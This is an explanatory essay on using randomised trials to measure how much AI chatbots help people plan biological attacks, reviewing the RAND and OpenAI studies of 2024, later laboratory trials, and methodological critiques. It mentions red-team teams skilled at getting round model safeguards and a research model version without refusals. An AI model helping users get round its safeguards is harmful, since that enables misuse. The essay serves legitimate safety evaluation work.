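# Randomised controlled trials as the standard for measuring AI uplift and the effects of safety interventions

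## What uplift is and how a randomised trial measures it

AI uplift is how much access to an AI system changes what people can do, compared with a stated alternative. In AI safety, the term mostly refers to harm, such as how much more a chatbot would help someone plan a biological attack than a search engine already could. Developers and governments want to measure uplift because a growing number of rules and company policies depend on risk evaluations. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites the EU AI Act, which mandates evaluations of the most capable models; state laws in New York and California that require public reporting; and the risk thresholds that AI developers have set for themselves.

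One way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial, the method medical researchers use to test drugs. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without an AI system, give everyone the same task and compare the results. The participants without AI form the control arm and can usually still use the internet. These studies are called uplift trials or human uplift studies. Cheaper methods include benchmarks and red-teaming. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions that testers put to the model itself. They need no human participants, but the strongest models now come close to the top score on many of them. In red-teaming, testers try to get dangerous output from a model and report what it produces. Unlike trials, neither method by itself measures a change in what a person can do. Researchers disagree about whether this should make trials the standard against which all other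 methods are checked.

The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for the field, lists four conflicting usages. RAND, an American policy research organisation, counts any increase in human performance from AI access as uplift. The UK government's AI Safety Institute ties the term to bad actors and harmful tasks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses it in much the same way but gives no method for measuring it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has used it for the gain of one model version over another, a comparison that involves no people. Despite its name, uplift can also be negative. In one of the first trials, people with AI did slightly worse than people without it.

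### One person, two outcomes

Suppose a volunteer with a chatbot writes a plan that experts score at 6 out of 10. That score alone doesn't establish uplift, because the same volunteer might have scored 6 with a search engine. Statisticians express the missing comparison with potential outcomes, a notation Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923. For person i, Yᵢ(1) is the result with AI, Yᵢ(0) is the result without it, and the uplift is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0).

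Researchers can observe only one of the two numbers. Rubin (2008), in *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis*, calls this the fundamental problem facing causal inference. Testing the same volunteer twice does not solve it, because someone who has attempted a task once knows more the second time. Rubin defines the unit of study as a person at a particular time, so a volunteer with a chatbot on Monday and the same volunteer without one on Tuesday are two units, each with one result missing.

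We therefore cannot measure an individual's uplift, but we can estimate the average across a group. This average treatment effect is the mean of Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0) over all N participants. An example with four invented people shows how a trial estimates it.

| Person | Score with AI, Y(1) | Score without AI, Y(0) | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 |

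The true average uplift is 1, but a researcher sees only one score in each row of this table. If she randomly assigns two people to each arm, there are six possible assignments. If A and B get the AI, their mean score is 5.5 and the mean for C and D is 1.5, so the apparent uplift is 4. If C and D get it instead, the apparent uplift is −2. The other four assignments give 1.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The average of all six is exactly 1, the true uplift, which is why statisticians call the difference between the arms an unbiased estimate.

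In a completely randomised trial with N_t of N people in the AI arm, every participant has the same chance, N_t/N, of being assigned to that arm, whatever their potential outcomes. The expected mean of the AI arm is therefore (1/N_t) × Σ (N_t/N) Yᵢ(1), which simplifies to the mean of Y(1) over the whole group. By the same reasoning, the control arm's expected mean is the mean of Y(0) over the whole group, so the expected difference between the arms is the average treatment effect. *Neymanian inference in randomized experiments* (2024) gives the formal version of this argument. Although the estimate is unbiased, a single trial's result can still be far from the true effect. In the four-person example, the six possible results range from −2 to 4. Larger arms reduce this spread.

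Random assignment also balances, in expectation, every other difference between people, including those nobody measured. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives a medical example of the error that can arise without it. In a set of records on kidney stones, open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a procedure using a small puncture in 83%. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Surgery looked worse overall because its patients more often had large stones, which respond worse to either treatment. Comparing people who choose to use chatbots with people who do not can produce the same error.

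The argument for unbiasedness requires two assumptions, which Rubin combined under the name "stable unit treatment value assumption". First, the treatment must be the same for everyone who receives it. If a developer updates the model halfway through a trial, early and late participants get different treatments and Y(1) no longer has a single meaning. Second, participants must not influence each other. If someone in the AI arm passes the model's advice to a friend in the control arm, the friend's result depends on another person's assignment. Both problems are less common in drug trials, because pills seldom change mid-trial and patients seldom share them. The 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that frequent model updates and the spread of AI into everyday tools make these assumptions harder to satisfy.

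### Risk difference, risk ratio and people who drop out

Many trials record success or failure instead of a score. In a hypothetical trial with 100 people in each arm, 20 people complete the task with AI and 10 complete it without. The risk difference is the success rate in the AI arm minus the rate in the control arm, or 20% − 10% = 10 percentage points. The risk ratio is the first rate divided by the second, which is 2. ("Risk" comes from epidemiology, where the outcome is usually a disease; in an uplift trial it means the proportion who succeed.) The two measures can give very different impressions of the same result. If only two people had succeeded with AI and one without, the ratio would still be 2, but the difference would be one percentage point. If nobody in the control arm had succeeded, the ratio would be undefined.

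Now suppose that 20 of the 100 people in the AI arm give up in the first week and nobody leaves the control arm. An analyst who counts only those who stayed gets 20 successes out of 80, or 25%, and a risk ratio of 2.5. But the people who left were probably the least likely to succeed, and people like them are still in the control arm, where they lower its success rate. The standard remedy is to count everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to, which medical researchers call intention-to-treat analysis. A person who leaves without completing the task counts as not having completed it, so the success rate returns to 20 out of 100. When the outcome is a score, people who left have none, so the analyst has to make an assumption about the missing scores.

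The same rule covers people who stay but ignore the AI. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), an early trial of GPT-4, participants in the AI arm could choose whether to use the model, and a small fraction never did. OpenAI made no adjustment for this, so it estimated the effect of access. It conceded that the figure might understate the model's strength, but pointed out that real attackers may also wrongly dismiss a tool. For a decision about releasing a model, access seems the right thing to measure, since nobody has to use a released model. An analyst who wants the effect of use can divide the effect of access by the share of people who used the model. If 80 of 100 people used it, and the offer alone changed nothing for the other 20, a 10-point effect of access implies a 12.5-point effect among users. Such corrections have limits,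 and Rubin remarks that an experiment in which 90% of patients ignore their assignment and many drop out may well be a worse guide than a careful study without randomisation.

### Three kinds of validity

A trial can meet all these requirements and still give misleading results. Methodologists distinguish the ways this can happen, and Paskov and colleagues group the problems of uplift trials into three categories.

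A trial has internal validity if access to the AI caused the difference between its arms. If people in the control arm secretly use a chatbot on their phones, which is called contamination, the gap between the arms shrinks and the trial understates uplift. OpenAI warned control participants that they would be disqualified for using any generative AI, including features built into search engines. It also confiscated the biology experts' phones and had a proctor watch their screens.

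External validity is whether the effect holds for other people, places and times. OpenAI recruited students to represent people with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology, but the students were more educated and experienced than planned, with a median age of 25. OpenAI therefore declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general.

Construct validity is whether the tasks, the treatment and the measures represent what they are meant to. One of OpenAI's measures was how complete a written answer was. Language models write at length, while people who search the web do not always write down every detail they find. As OpenAI noted, a higher completeness score in the AI arm may therefore reflect longer answers rather than more knowledge.

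*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* keeps a fourth heading from the older literature, which covers whether the numbers are sufficient to support the claim. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Statistical power is the probability that a trial will find a significant difference if an effect of a given size exists. A null result is a finding of no significant difference, and it is weak evidence that there is no effect if the trial had low power. This matters for the two studies that brought trials into AI safety.

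### The two studies of January 2024

Before 2024 the evidence on chatbots and biological weapons came largely from red-teaming. Testers had shown that models would share worrying information, but not that the models helped anyone more than the internet did. In October 2023 an executive order by President Biden required companies that deploy the most advanced systems to test whether people could use them to produce biological or nuclear weapons. On 25 January, RAND's newsletter *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) announced a first attempt at a controlled comparison, and OpenAI published its own six days later.

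*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a RAND red-team exercise with random assignment. Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups, including a doomsday cult and a private military company, in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a language model the report calls LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. The teams had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan of attack. Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans for feasibility on a scale from 1 to 9, discussed their disagreements and scored again. The main measure, viability, was the geometric mean of the biological and operational scores, so a plan weak on either side could not score well.

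Plans from teams with a language model scored 3.30 on average, and plans from internet-only teams scored 3.52. The difference of −0.22 had a p-value of 0.64, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the AI had no effect. Compared with the internet-only plans, plans made with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher and plans made with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. No plan reached the scale's satisfactory range.

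With eight teams against four, the trial was very unlikely to find a significant difference unless the effect was large. Mouton and colleagues put the smallest difference they could detect at about 1 point and estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take ten times the sample. The 1-point figure is itself optimistic. The test statistic they report implies a standard error of about 0.45, so an observed difference of about 1 point would only just be significant, and a trial of this size would miss a true effect of 1 point about half the time. The same figures give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8, so the data are compatible with a gain of most of a point.

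The differences between teams were large enough to hide any effect of the AI. Two extra teams with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models had access to a model and scored 2.12 and 1.25. Another extra team, whose members were skilled at getting round a model's safeguards, had the highest score, 5.24, mostly because they read the scientific literature diligently. Their plan also skipped the formal discussion round, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

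Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the capability of the language models of summer 2023. The scores alone do not support such a firm conclusion. The chat logs give it some support, since the researchers found no output in them that gave a team a meaningful advantage over using the internet. The report also acknowledges that its results could not disprove that a risk exists. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected to RAND's broader claim that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, because the study had tested only the writing of plans.

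OpenAI used more people and a narrower task. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, it randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet and GPT-4. Everyone answered five written questions, one for each stage of making a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which arm each answer came from. OpenAI also recorded how long participants took and how hard they found each task.

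With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students, and completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. Running many tests will produce some significant results by chance, so the correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Five measures on five tasks in two groups make 50 tests, which would lower the threshold to 0.001. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that if it had tested only total accuracy, without the correction, the difference would have been significant. Walsh reports that critics focused on this acknowledgement.

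Both sides have a point. The correction is normal practice when researchers haven't chosen a main outcome in advance. But it reduces false alarms by allowing more misses, and OpenAI built the study as a tripwire, for which it said a missed danger is far worse than a false alarm. If OpenAI had named total accuracy as its main outcome before the trial, there would have been little to dispute. As it is, the result is best read as a hint of modest uplift for experts, from a study that OpenAI said could detect only very large effects.

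Walsh also criticised the scoring because a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones and could score the same as someone who had found nothing. Participants in both studies did only written work, so the studies did not test whether AI helps people at a laboratory bench. Later studies did, including a trial with 153 novices.

### Uplift to attackers and harm prevented by safeguards

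The two studies also differed in which version of a model people used, which affects what they measured. RAND's teams used models with safeguards in place. LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. OpenAI gave its experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while its students had the standard version. The study cannot show whether the students gained less because of refusals or because of inexperience, since the groups differed in both respects and OpenAI did not assign the model versions at random.

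Suppose that 10% of people complete some harmful task with the internet alone, 20% with an AI system that has no safeguards, and 12% with the same system plus a filter that blocks dangerous requests. The uplift is 10 percentage points without the filter and 2 with it, so the filter reduces success by 8 points. A trial that compares only the filtered system with the internet would find the 2-point uplift but cannot show whether it is small because the model is weak or because the filter is good. RAND's null result has this ambiguity. To measure a safety intervention's effect, researchers have to randomly assign people to the AI with the intervention or the AI without it, which neither study did.

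Uplift and the effect of a safety intervention can also concern different people. Uplift may be measured for malicious users, while a safety intervention may be a change in product design meant to protect ordinary users, in which case the outcome to measure is what happens to those ordinary users. To turn a trial's success rate into an estimate of the harm attackers would do, an analyst also needs to know how many people would make the attempt and how much damage a success would do. A trial with volunteers cannot provide either number.

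## The case for randomised trials as the reference method

Supporters of trials trust random assignment above any other method for measuring uplift, so they would believe a good trial over a benchmark if the two disagreed. They make this claim only about uplift, and accept that a study with volunteers cannot predict how many people will attempt an attack.

Few advocates of randomised trials want them to replace other tests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* uses the strongest wording, calling trials the gold standard and random assignment the only credible way to estimate the effect of making AI available. Yet it also recommends the best available non-randomised design where a trial is infeasible, and treats any single study as evidence about one particular combination of model, task and people. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring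 Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, come closest to proposing a reference method. They ran a laboratory trial with 153 novices and want studies in the physical world to validate AI safety assessments, but they add that their own result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, conclude from their interviews that no single uplift study can settle whether a system is safe. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects part of the case for trials, arguing that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense in uplift studies, which should describe how AI changes people's behaviour.

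### Risk claims are causal claims

A developer who claims that a model would not significantly help a novice make a biological weapon is making a claim about uplift, and so about cause and effect, even if the developer supports it with test scores.

*Principles and Guidelines* offers a template for claims about uplift. A well-formed claim specifies the people and the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change with its confidence interval, the alternative used for comparison and the period of study. A benchmark score omits most of these details. Red-teaming involves people, but Paskov and colleagues point out that it often lacks the controlled structure needed for a reliable causal estimate.

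A model with expert knowledge will not necessarily help someone who has none. The novice must be able to get the knowledge out of the model, recognise its errors and act on the rest. Even skilled users may not benefit from access to a model. Paskov and colleagues cite a trial by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, in which access to AI did not improve the performance of experienced programmers.

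### People who choose AI differ from people who do not

A cheaper way to compare people with and without AI is to find some who already use it and some who do not. The trouble is that this comparison adds two quantities together. Write E[Y | group] for the average result in a group. Then:

E[Y(1) | users] − E[Y(0) | non-users] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | users] + (E[Y(0) | users] − E[Y(0) | non-users])

The first term on the right is the uplift among users. The second is selection bias, the gap that would have existed between the two groups if nobody had used AI. Suppose users score 6 on average and non-users score 4. If the users would have scored 5.5 without AI, then 0.5 points of the 2-point difference are uplift and 1.5 are selection bias. Random assignment makes the selection bias zero in expectation.

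Analysts can try to remove the bias by comparing users and non-users with the same education and experience. This works only for recorded characteristics, and datasets rarely include persistence or curiosity. The remaining bias could go in either direction. Early adopters of AI tend to be more technically skilled, which would inflate the apparent uplift, while people who turn to a chatbot because they are stuck would reduce it.

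Randomisation protects only the comparison between a trial's arms, so self-selection can still bias comparisons within an arm. Hong and colleagues found that participants who used the AI more were not significantly more successful at one of the tasks, growing cells, and read this as evidence against a simple relationship between the amount of use and success. But participants chose how much to use the AI. If those who were struggling asked the most questions, the comparison could hide a real benefit.

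Medicine has a well-known example of selection bias, which Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, describes in the Australian Treasury's *Data‑driven decisions* (2024), a speech on policy trials. In 1976 the Nurses' Health Study began following more than 100,000 nurses. Those who chose to take hormone replacement therapy after the menopause had half the heart disease risk of those who did not. By the late 1990s about two-fifths of postmenopausal women in the United States took hormones, mostly to protect their hearts, although no randomised trial had tested whether the therapy prevented heart disease.

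By then, the US National Institutes of Health had funded two trials, which began in 1993 and compared hormones with a placebo. The results did not support hormone therapy as a way to prevent heart disease. One trial stopped early because its safety board saw some evidence of harm.

The nurses' study was larger than the trials, but a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of uplift and selection bias combined, without removing the bias. If the women who chose hormones were already healthier, they would have had fewer heart attacks even without them. Selection may not explain the whole discrepancy, since the women in the trials could also have differed from the nurses in age or in when they started treatment. The trials could still estimate the therapy's effect on their own participants without anyone having to guess how healthy each woman would have been without it.

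Leigh also describes a case where statistical adjustment failed. Trials had shown that statins reduce deaths from heart disease. But in a database covering the whole Danish population, people who took statins were a quarter more likely to die of cardiovascular causes, because doctors prescribe the drugs to people at high risk. Researchers adjusted for every variable in the database and still could not reproduce the benefit. In the same data, statins appeared to lower the risk of cancer by 15%, but trials with more than 10,000 cancer cases found no such effect.

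An advocate picked both examples, so they show that large observational studies can be badly wrong, but not how often. Leigh himself calls large datasets a valuable complement to trials. He also accepts some non-trial evidence, such as studies of people whose genes make them unable to tolerate alcohol, because chance rather than choice determined who was in each group.

A more important limit on the analogy is that developers who assess weapons risks seldom compare people who chose to use a chatbot with people who did not. They mostly use benchmarks and red-teaming, which have different weaknesses. The hormone example is a strong argument against inferring uplift from usage data, but supporters of trials have to rely on the earlier argument against benchmarks, that testing a model does not measure what people can do with it.

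### Developers who judge their own products

AI developers usually run the tests used to decide whether their own models are safe to sell. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, cites cases from other industries: Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, tobacco companies funded flawed research, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

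Self-interest can affect a result even when nobody falsifies data. An analyst who has seen the data can choose which outcome to emphasise, whom to exclude and where to set the threshold for success. Pre-registration limits this freedom by having researchers file a time-stamped record of their main outcome and methods before the study starts. Readers can then tell planned analyses from those added later.

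Hong and colleagues registered their trial before participants began, and registered a detailed statistical plan later, while they still did not know who was in which arm. Their main outcome was completion of a sequence of three laboratory tasks, which 5.2% of the AI arm and 6.6% of the control arm managed. An analyst looking for uplift could instead have led with the cell-growing task and counted only regular attenders, of whom 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without (p = 0.025). Among everyone randomised, the difference on that task was smaller (p = 0.059). Because the registration named the main outcome, readers can see that the more striking result is secondary.

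Blinding, or keeping people unaware of who is in which arm, also limits the same freedom. In this trial the investigator, the analysts and nearly all the staff were blind. Participants worked under pseudonyms, and two coordinators with no part in the scoring collected samples from both arms and shuffled them together. An independent statistician assigned people to arms using random numbers from a public source, at times registered in advance, so nobody could repeat the draw until it gave a convenient result. After the trial ended, the researchers lowered the success threshold for one task, which would normally look suspicious, but they did so before they knew which arm the change would favour.

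Blinding is harder when the outcome is a written plan, since a grader may recognise a chatbot's style. Neither blinding nor pre-registration requires randomisation. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to pre-register which benchmark results would change their conclusions, and graders of red-team output can also be blinded. The Vioxx case is a better argument for registration and disclosure than for randomisation itself, because randomised trials were already routine in Merck's industry.

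### What participants know and expect

A trial of a chatbot cannot use a placebo as a drug trial can, because people can tell whether they are talking to a chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends giving both arms the same interface, with the AI features switched off for the control arm. This removes differences in layout, but participants still know which arm they are in.

Participants' knowledge of whether they have been given AI can bias the result in either direction. People with AI may work harder because they think the researchers expect them to do well, or because the tool is new to them. People without it may become discouraged and put in less effort (resentful demoralisation), which makes uplift look larger. They may also try harder to prove that they can manage without AI (compensatory rivalry), which makes uplift look smaller.

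Hong and colleagues found that between the second and eighth weeks, participants in the control arm became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while those who had AI became less convinced that it was helping. Control participants who believe they are missing out might become discouraged. However, participants in both arms reported similar levels of effort and frustration on a standard questionnaire. This is some evidence against a large discouragement effect, although it depends on people judging their own effort accurately.

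Paskov and colleagues say that researchers must decide whether to treat participants' expectations as a source of error or as part of realistic AI use. The answer seems to differ between the arms. A real attacker with a chatbot also knows that he has it, so any confidence this gives him belongs in an estimate of the effect of access. Participants in the control arm may become discouraged or compete with the treatment arm because they know that others were given AI. A real attacker without AI has not had that experience, so these reactions are the more serious problem for estimates of misuse.

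### Attempts to set a standard

A badly run trial is a poor reference method, and outsiders often cannot tell how well a developer ran one. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that developers' reports don't always make clear whether participants had a day or a week. Of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews, three were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons.

*Principles and Guidelines* is the most detailed attempt at common rules. Its five principles are the four kinds of validity plus the principle that other people should be able to check and repeat the work, and it turns these into 33 guidelines. One is that researchers should register their protocol and explain every departure from it. Another is that they should state separately whether participants, staff, graders and analysts were blind, and measure how closely graders agree.

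The most demanding guideline replaces the usual significance threshold of 0.05 with 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI. By a standard calculation, this raises the number of participants a trial needs by about 70% at 80% power. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when no better estimate exists. A two-arm trial would then need about 330 to 590 people, whereas the median study in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had 110. Like the correction OpenAI applied, the stricter threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed dangers. The guideline partly addresses this by recommending exact p-values and confidence intervals and by treating significance as a matter of degree.

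A further guideline is that researchers should disclose any support from a company whose product they are testing, including free access to its models. Hong and colleagues disclose that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund their trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. They say that funders had no authority over the design. Disclosure does not rule out influence, but it helps readers know where to look for it.

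*Principles and Guidelines* describes itself as a starting point, and nobody has yet tested whether following it improves research. Its rules are also hard to adopt piecemeal. For example, registering a study does little good if the researchers then report only some of its outcomes.

STREAM is narrower, with 28 criteria for how developers report benchmark tests for chemical and biological risks. Only an appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies. A sample passage for a developer's report ranks an uplift study as the primary evidence, above red-teaming and a benchmark, but the standard does not require that ranking.

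According to the appendix, researchers should report how they chose the task, what they meant by "novice", how they prevented cheating and whether the model's safeguards were on. That last detail would help readers interpret a null result like RAND's. The appendix also suggests training both arms to use AI, in case the training teaches some biology. Hong and colleagues did this by giving everyone a four-hour course before randomisation. Where details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

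For everything else, the appendix refers to existing medical rules. SPIRIT lists what a trial's protocol should contain, CONSORT lists what the report of its results should contain, and ICH E9 sets out statistical principles for matters such as missing data. Borrowing these rules is practical. Hong and colleagues, for example, report that their trial meets the 2025 version of CONSORT. But SPIRIT and CONSORT cover only documentation, so a trial can satisfy them while testing the wrong task. Medicine's rules also assume a treatment that stays the same during the trial. Adaptations of SPIRIT and CONSORT for medical AI do call for researchers to record software versions and updates, but according to *Principles and Guidelines*, even these do not fully suit general-purpose models.

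## The case against treating trials as a gold standard

Better rules for running and reporting trials would not satisfy critics who object to ranking one method above the rest in advance. In *Are RCTs the gold standard?* (2007), the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright answers that there is no gold standard, and argues that the best method depends on what an investigator wants to find out and what she already knows. Deaton and Cartwright, in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), develop the argument for economics and social policy. They write that they are not opposed to trials, "only magical thinking about them". John Worrall, another philosopher, goes further and questions the reasons for randomising at all.

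These critics took their examples from medicine and economics, and some of their arguments apply to AI uplift much better than others.

### Chance differences between the arms

Random assignment balances the arms only on average, and researchers run a trial only once. Deaton and Cartwright divide the result of a single trial into two parts:

difference between the arms = average effect on the people treated + (S̄₁ − S̄₀)

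Here S̄₁ and S̄₀ are the combined contributions of all causes other than the treatment to the average result in the treatment and control arms. In an uplift trial, those causes might include patience, steady hands and knowledge of school biology. Randomisation makes the difference between S̄₁ and S̄₀ zero on average but does not limit its size in any one trial.

For example, suppose that two of ten novices have an unrecognised gift for laboratory work. Of the 252 ways to divide ten people into two arms of five, 112 (44%) put both gifted people in the same arm. The trial could then find uplift where there is none, or miss it where it exists. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* points out that this kind of bad luck doesn't make a trial biased, but it could still mislead a developer who has only one result to go on.

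Larger arms make severe imbalance less likely. If 20 of 100 people had the gift, the chance that all 20 would land in the same arm would be below one in a million. *The role of causal criteria in causal inferences* quotes the epidemiologist Sander Greenland's general point that researchers can make severe imbalance as improbable as they like by enlarging the arms. Deaton and Cartwright object that nobody can say how large is large enough without knowing what the other causes are. There may be a great many, and the most important may be one that nobody has thought of.

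The best reply comes from the statistician Stephen Senn, who argues that a trial doesn't need balanced arms for its statistics to be valid. Deaton and Cartwright cite him and accept this point. Researchers calculate the standard error from how much results vary within each arm, and that variation reflects all the causes, however many there are. If hidden talent matters a lot, the results vary more and the confidence interval is wider.

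The remaining part of the objection is a warning against treating a trial's estimate as the truth. Deaton and Cartwright found this mistake in a manual from the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, which says readers can be confident that the estimated impact is the true one. Reporting a confidence interval avoids the mistake. The wide interval around RAND's result already allows for the possibility that the better planners happened to be in the internet-only teams.

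Standard errors can mislead when a few people gain far more than everyone else. Deaton and Cartwright simulated trials of a treatment that had no average effect in the population but produced very large gains for a few people. A test at the usual 5% threshold should wrongly find an effect in 5% of such trials. It did so in 14% of trials with 25 people in each arm and 6% of trials with 500, partly because the results depended heavily on which arm the few big gainers were in. This is a concern for uplift measured in scores or hours. It matters less when the outcome is success or failure, because each person can add at most one success, although rare successes make any effect hard to detect.

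### Reasons for leaving assignment to chance

Researchers who know something about their participants can often get more precise estimates by using that knowledge to assign them to groups than by assigning them purely at random. William Gosset, a statistician at the Guinness brewery, argued in the early days of randomised field trials that his planned layouts were more precise than random ones. Modern trials get much of this benefit by stratifying, which means sorting people by a characteristic that probably matters and then randomising within each group. OpenAI did this when it randomised biologists and students separately. Deaton and Cartwright approve of stratification, but note that it relies on the kind of background knowledge that enthusiasts say trials don't need.

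Worrall's most troubling case concerns newborns with a dangerous lung condition. As Deaton and Cartwright retell it, doctors in the 1970s developed a machine called ECMO that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In early use, the death rate fell from 80% to 20%. The doctors still felt obliged to run a randomised trial, with a rule that shifted the odds of assignment towards whichever treatment was succeeding. One baby received the conventional treatment and died, while 11 received ECMO and lived. Other doctors wanted a more standard trial. In that trial, four of the ten babies in the control arm died, and none of the nine who received ECMO did.

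Some effects are too large to need a trial. If novices began to complete a task that no novice had ever managed, a government would not need a control group to take the danger seriously. But the effects in the uplift trials described so far were small or absent, and ordinary differences between two groups of people could create or hide an effect of that size. The ethical objection to trials is also much weaker here, because going without a chatbot for a few weeks does not harm a volunteer.

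Worrall himself accepts one practical argument for random assignment, that it stops doctors from choosing which patients get the new treatment, though any other rule that left them no discretion would work as well. Deaton and Cartwright add another, from work by Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues on experimenters who face a hostile audience. An experimenter who assigns people according to his own beliefs about what matters will persuade only those who share them, whereas sceptics can accept a random draw.

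Deaton and Cartwright think this is a poor model for science, where researchers should build on what they know. But they concede that randomisation is appropriate when there is good reason to doubt the experimenter's good faith, and they distinguish science from the work of a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration. Their reasoning therefore supports using trials when a company tests whether its own product is too dangerous to sell, because the company has an obvious conflict of interest.

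### Carrying a result elsewhere

Cartwright divides methods into "clinchers" and "vouchers". A clincher guarantees its conclusion if its assumptions are true. An ideal trial is a clincher because, if all other causes of success are equally common in both arms and success is more frequent in the AI arm, the AI must have caused success in at least some participants. Vouching evidence, such as a large and varied collection of results, supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Medicine's guidelines favour clinchers, but Cartwright (2011) observes that physics relies mainly on vouching evidence.

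A clincher gives certainty only about the people in the study. To conclude that the AI would also help some members of another population, we must also assume that the population includes the kind of people whom the AI helped and that causes work the same way for them there. The trial provides no evidence for either assumption. Cartwright adds that a deductive argument is no more secure than its least secure premise. If we are 95% sure of a trial's result but only 50% sure that it carries over to real attackers, the argument justifies at most 50% confidence in the conclusion about attackers.

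Repeating a trial may not show whether its result will hold under new conditions. Deaton and Cartwright illustrate this with Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken that learns, over many mornings, to expect food when the farmer arrives, until on Christmas morning he wrings her neck. The result had been replicated many times, but the chicken did not know why the farmer was feeding her.

A trial's result may not hold elsewhere because a cause usually produces its effect only when other conditions are present. A television left on overnight burns a house down only if, say, the wiring is faulty and there is something flammable nearby. Deaton and Cartwright call such conditions support factors. They write the effect of a treatment on person i as θ(wᵢ), where wᵢ lists that person's support factors, so the average effect depends on how common those factors are. Suppose a chatbot raises success by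 20 percentage points among people who can recognise a failed experiment, and does nothing for the rest. A trial in which half the participants have this ability would correctly find an average gain of 10 points, but the average gain would be 2 points in a population where only one person in ten has it.

Real programmes vary at least as much. Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 estimates of how school attendance changes when governments pay poor families to send their children to school, ranging from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38. In *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, Genin and Grote (2021) describe a similar problem, drawn from an earlier field study. Google Health installed an AI system to detect eye disease in 11 clinics in Thailand. The software accepted only high-quality images and rejected more than a fifth of the clinics' images, many of which staff had taken in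 poor light. Slow internet connections caused further trouble. Software that performs well in a university hospital may be of little use in clinics like these.

Advocates of trials can reply that every method has this problem, and Deaton and Cartwright agree. In *Comments On*, a response to their paper, Guido Imbens (2018) grants that experiments cannot answer every question and can be difficult to carry out. But he credits the turn towards experiments and careful causal reasoning with making empirical economics far more credible than it was before the mid-1980s, and says it would be disappointing if their critique reversed it. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* makes a more limited defence, arguing that random assignment allows a fair comparison even among whichever patients happen to turn up, but that applying the result to other patients requires a separate assumption.

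Deaton and Cartwright argue that an observational study may cover the whole population of interest, for instance through administrative records, avoiding the need to extrapolate. This point is strong for welfare policy but weak for AI misuse, because no government keeps records of would-be attackers with and without chatbots. Benchmarks require even more extrapolation than trials, since their results have to carry over from a model's answers to human performance, as well as from one group of people to another.

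Statisticians have developed ways to adjust a trial's result for a different population. The simplest is to estimate the effect for each type of participant, then weight each type by its share of the target population. In the chatbot example, this would change the estimate from 10 points to the correct 2. *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, a review of such methods, lists their assumptions, including exchangeability (people with the same recorded characteristics would respond alike in either population) and positivity (every type of person in the target population had some chance of being in the trial). Both assumptions are hard to check for people researchers cannot recruit.

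A trial alone cannot establish how much an AI system would help attackers, which is a serious objection to treating its result as a measure of real-world risk. People can easily start treating a result from one setting as if it held in others. In RAND's health insurance experiment in the United States, medical spending fell by 0.1% to 0.2% for each 1% increase in what patients paid. Deaton and Cartwright report that policymakers have since used this figure as if it were a constant of nature, although recent studies have not reproduced it.

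### Who gains from access

Doctors and economists often want to know a treatment's average effect. For weapons risks, the average may be the wrong quantity to measure, because a few capable people could do most of the harm.

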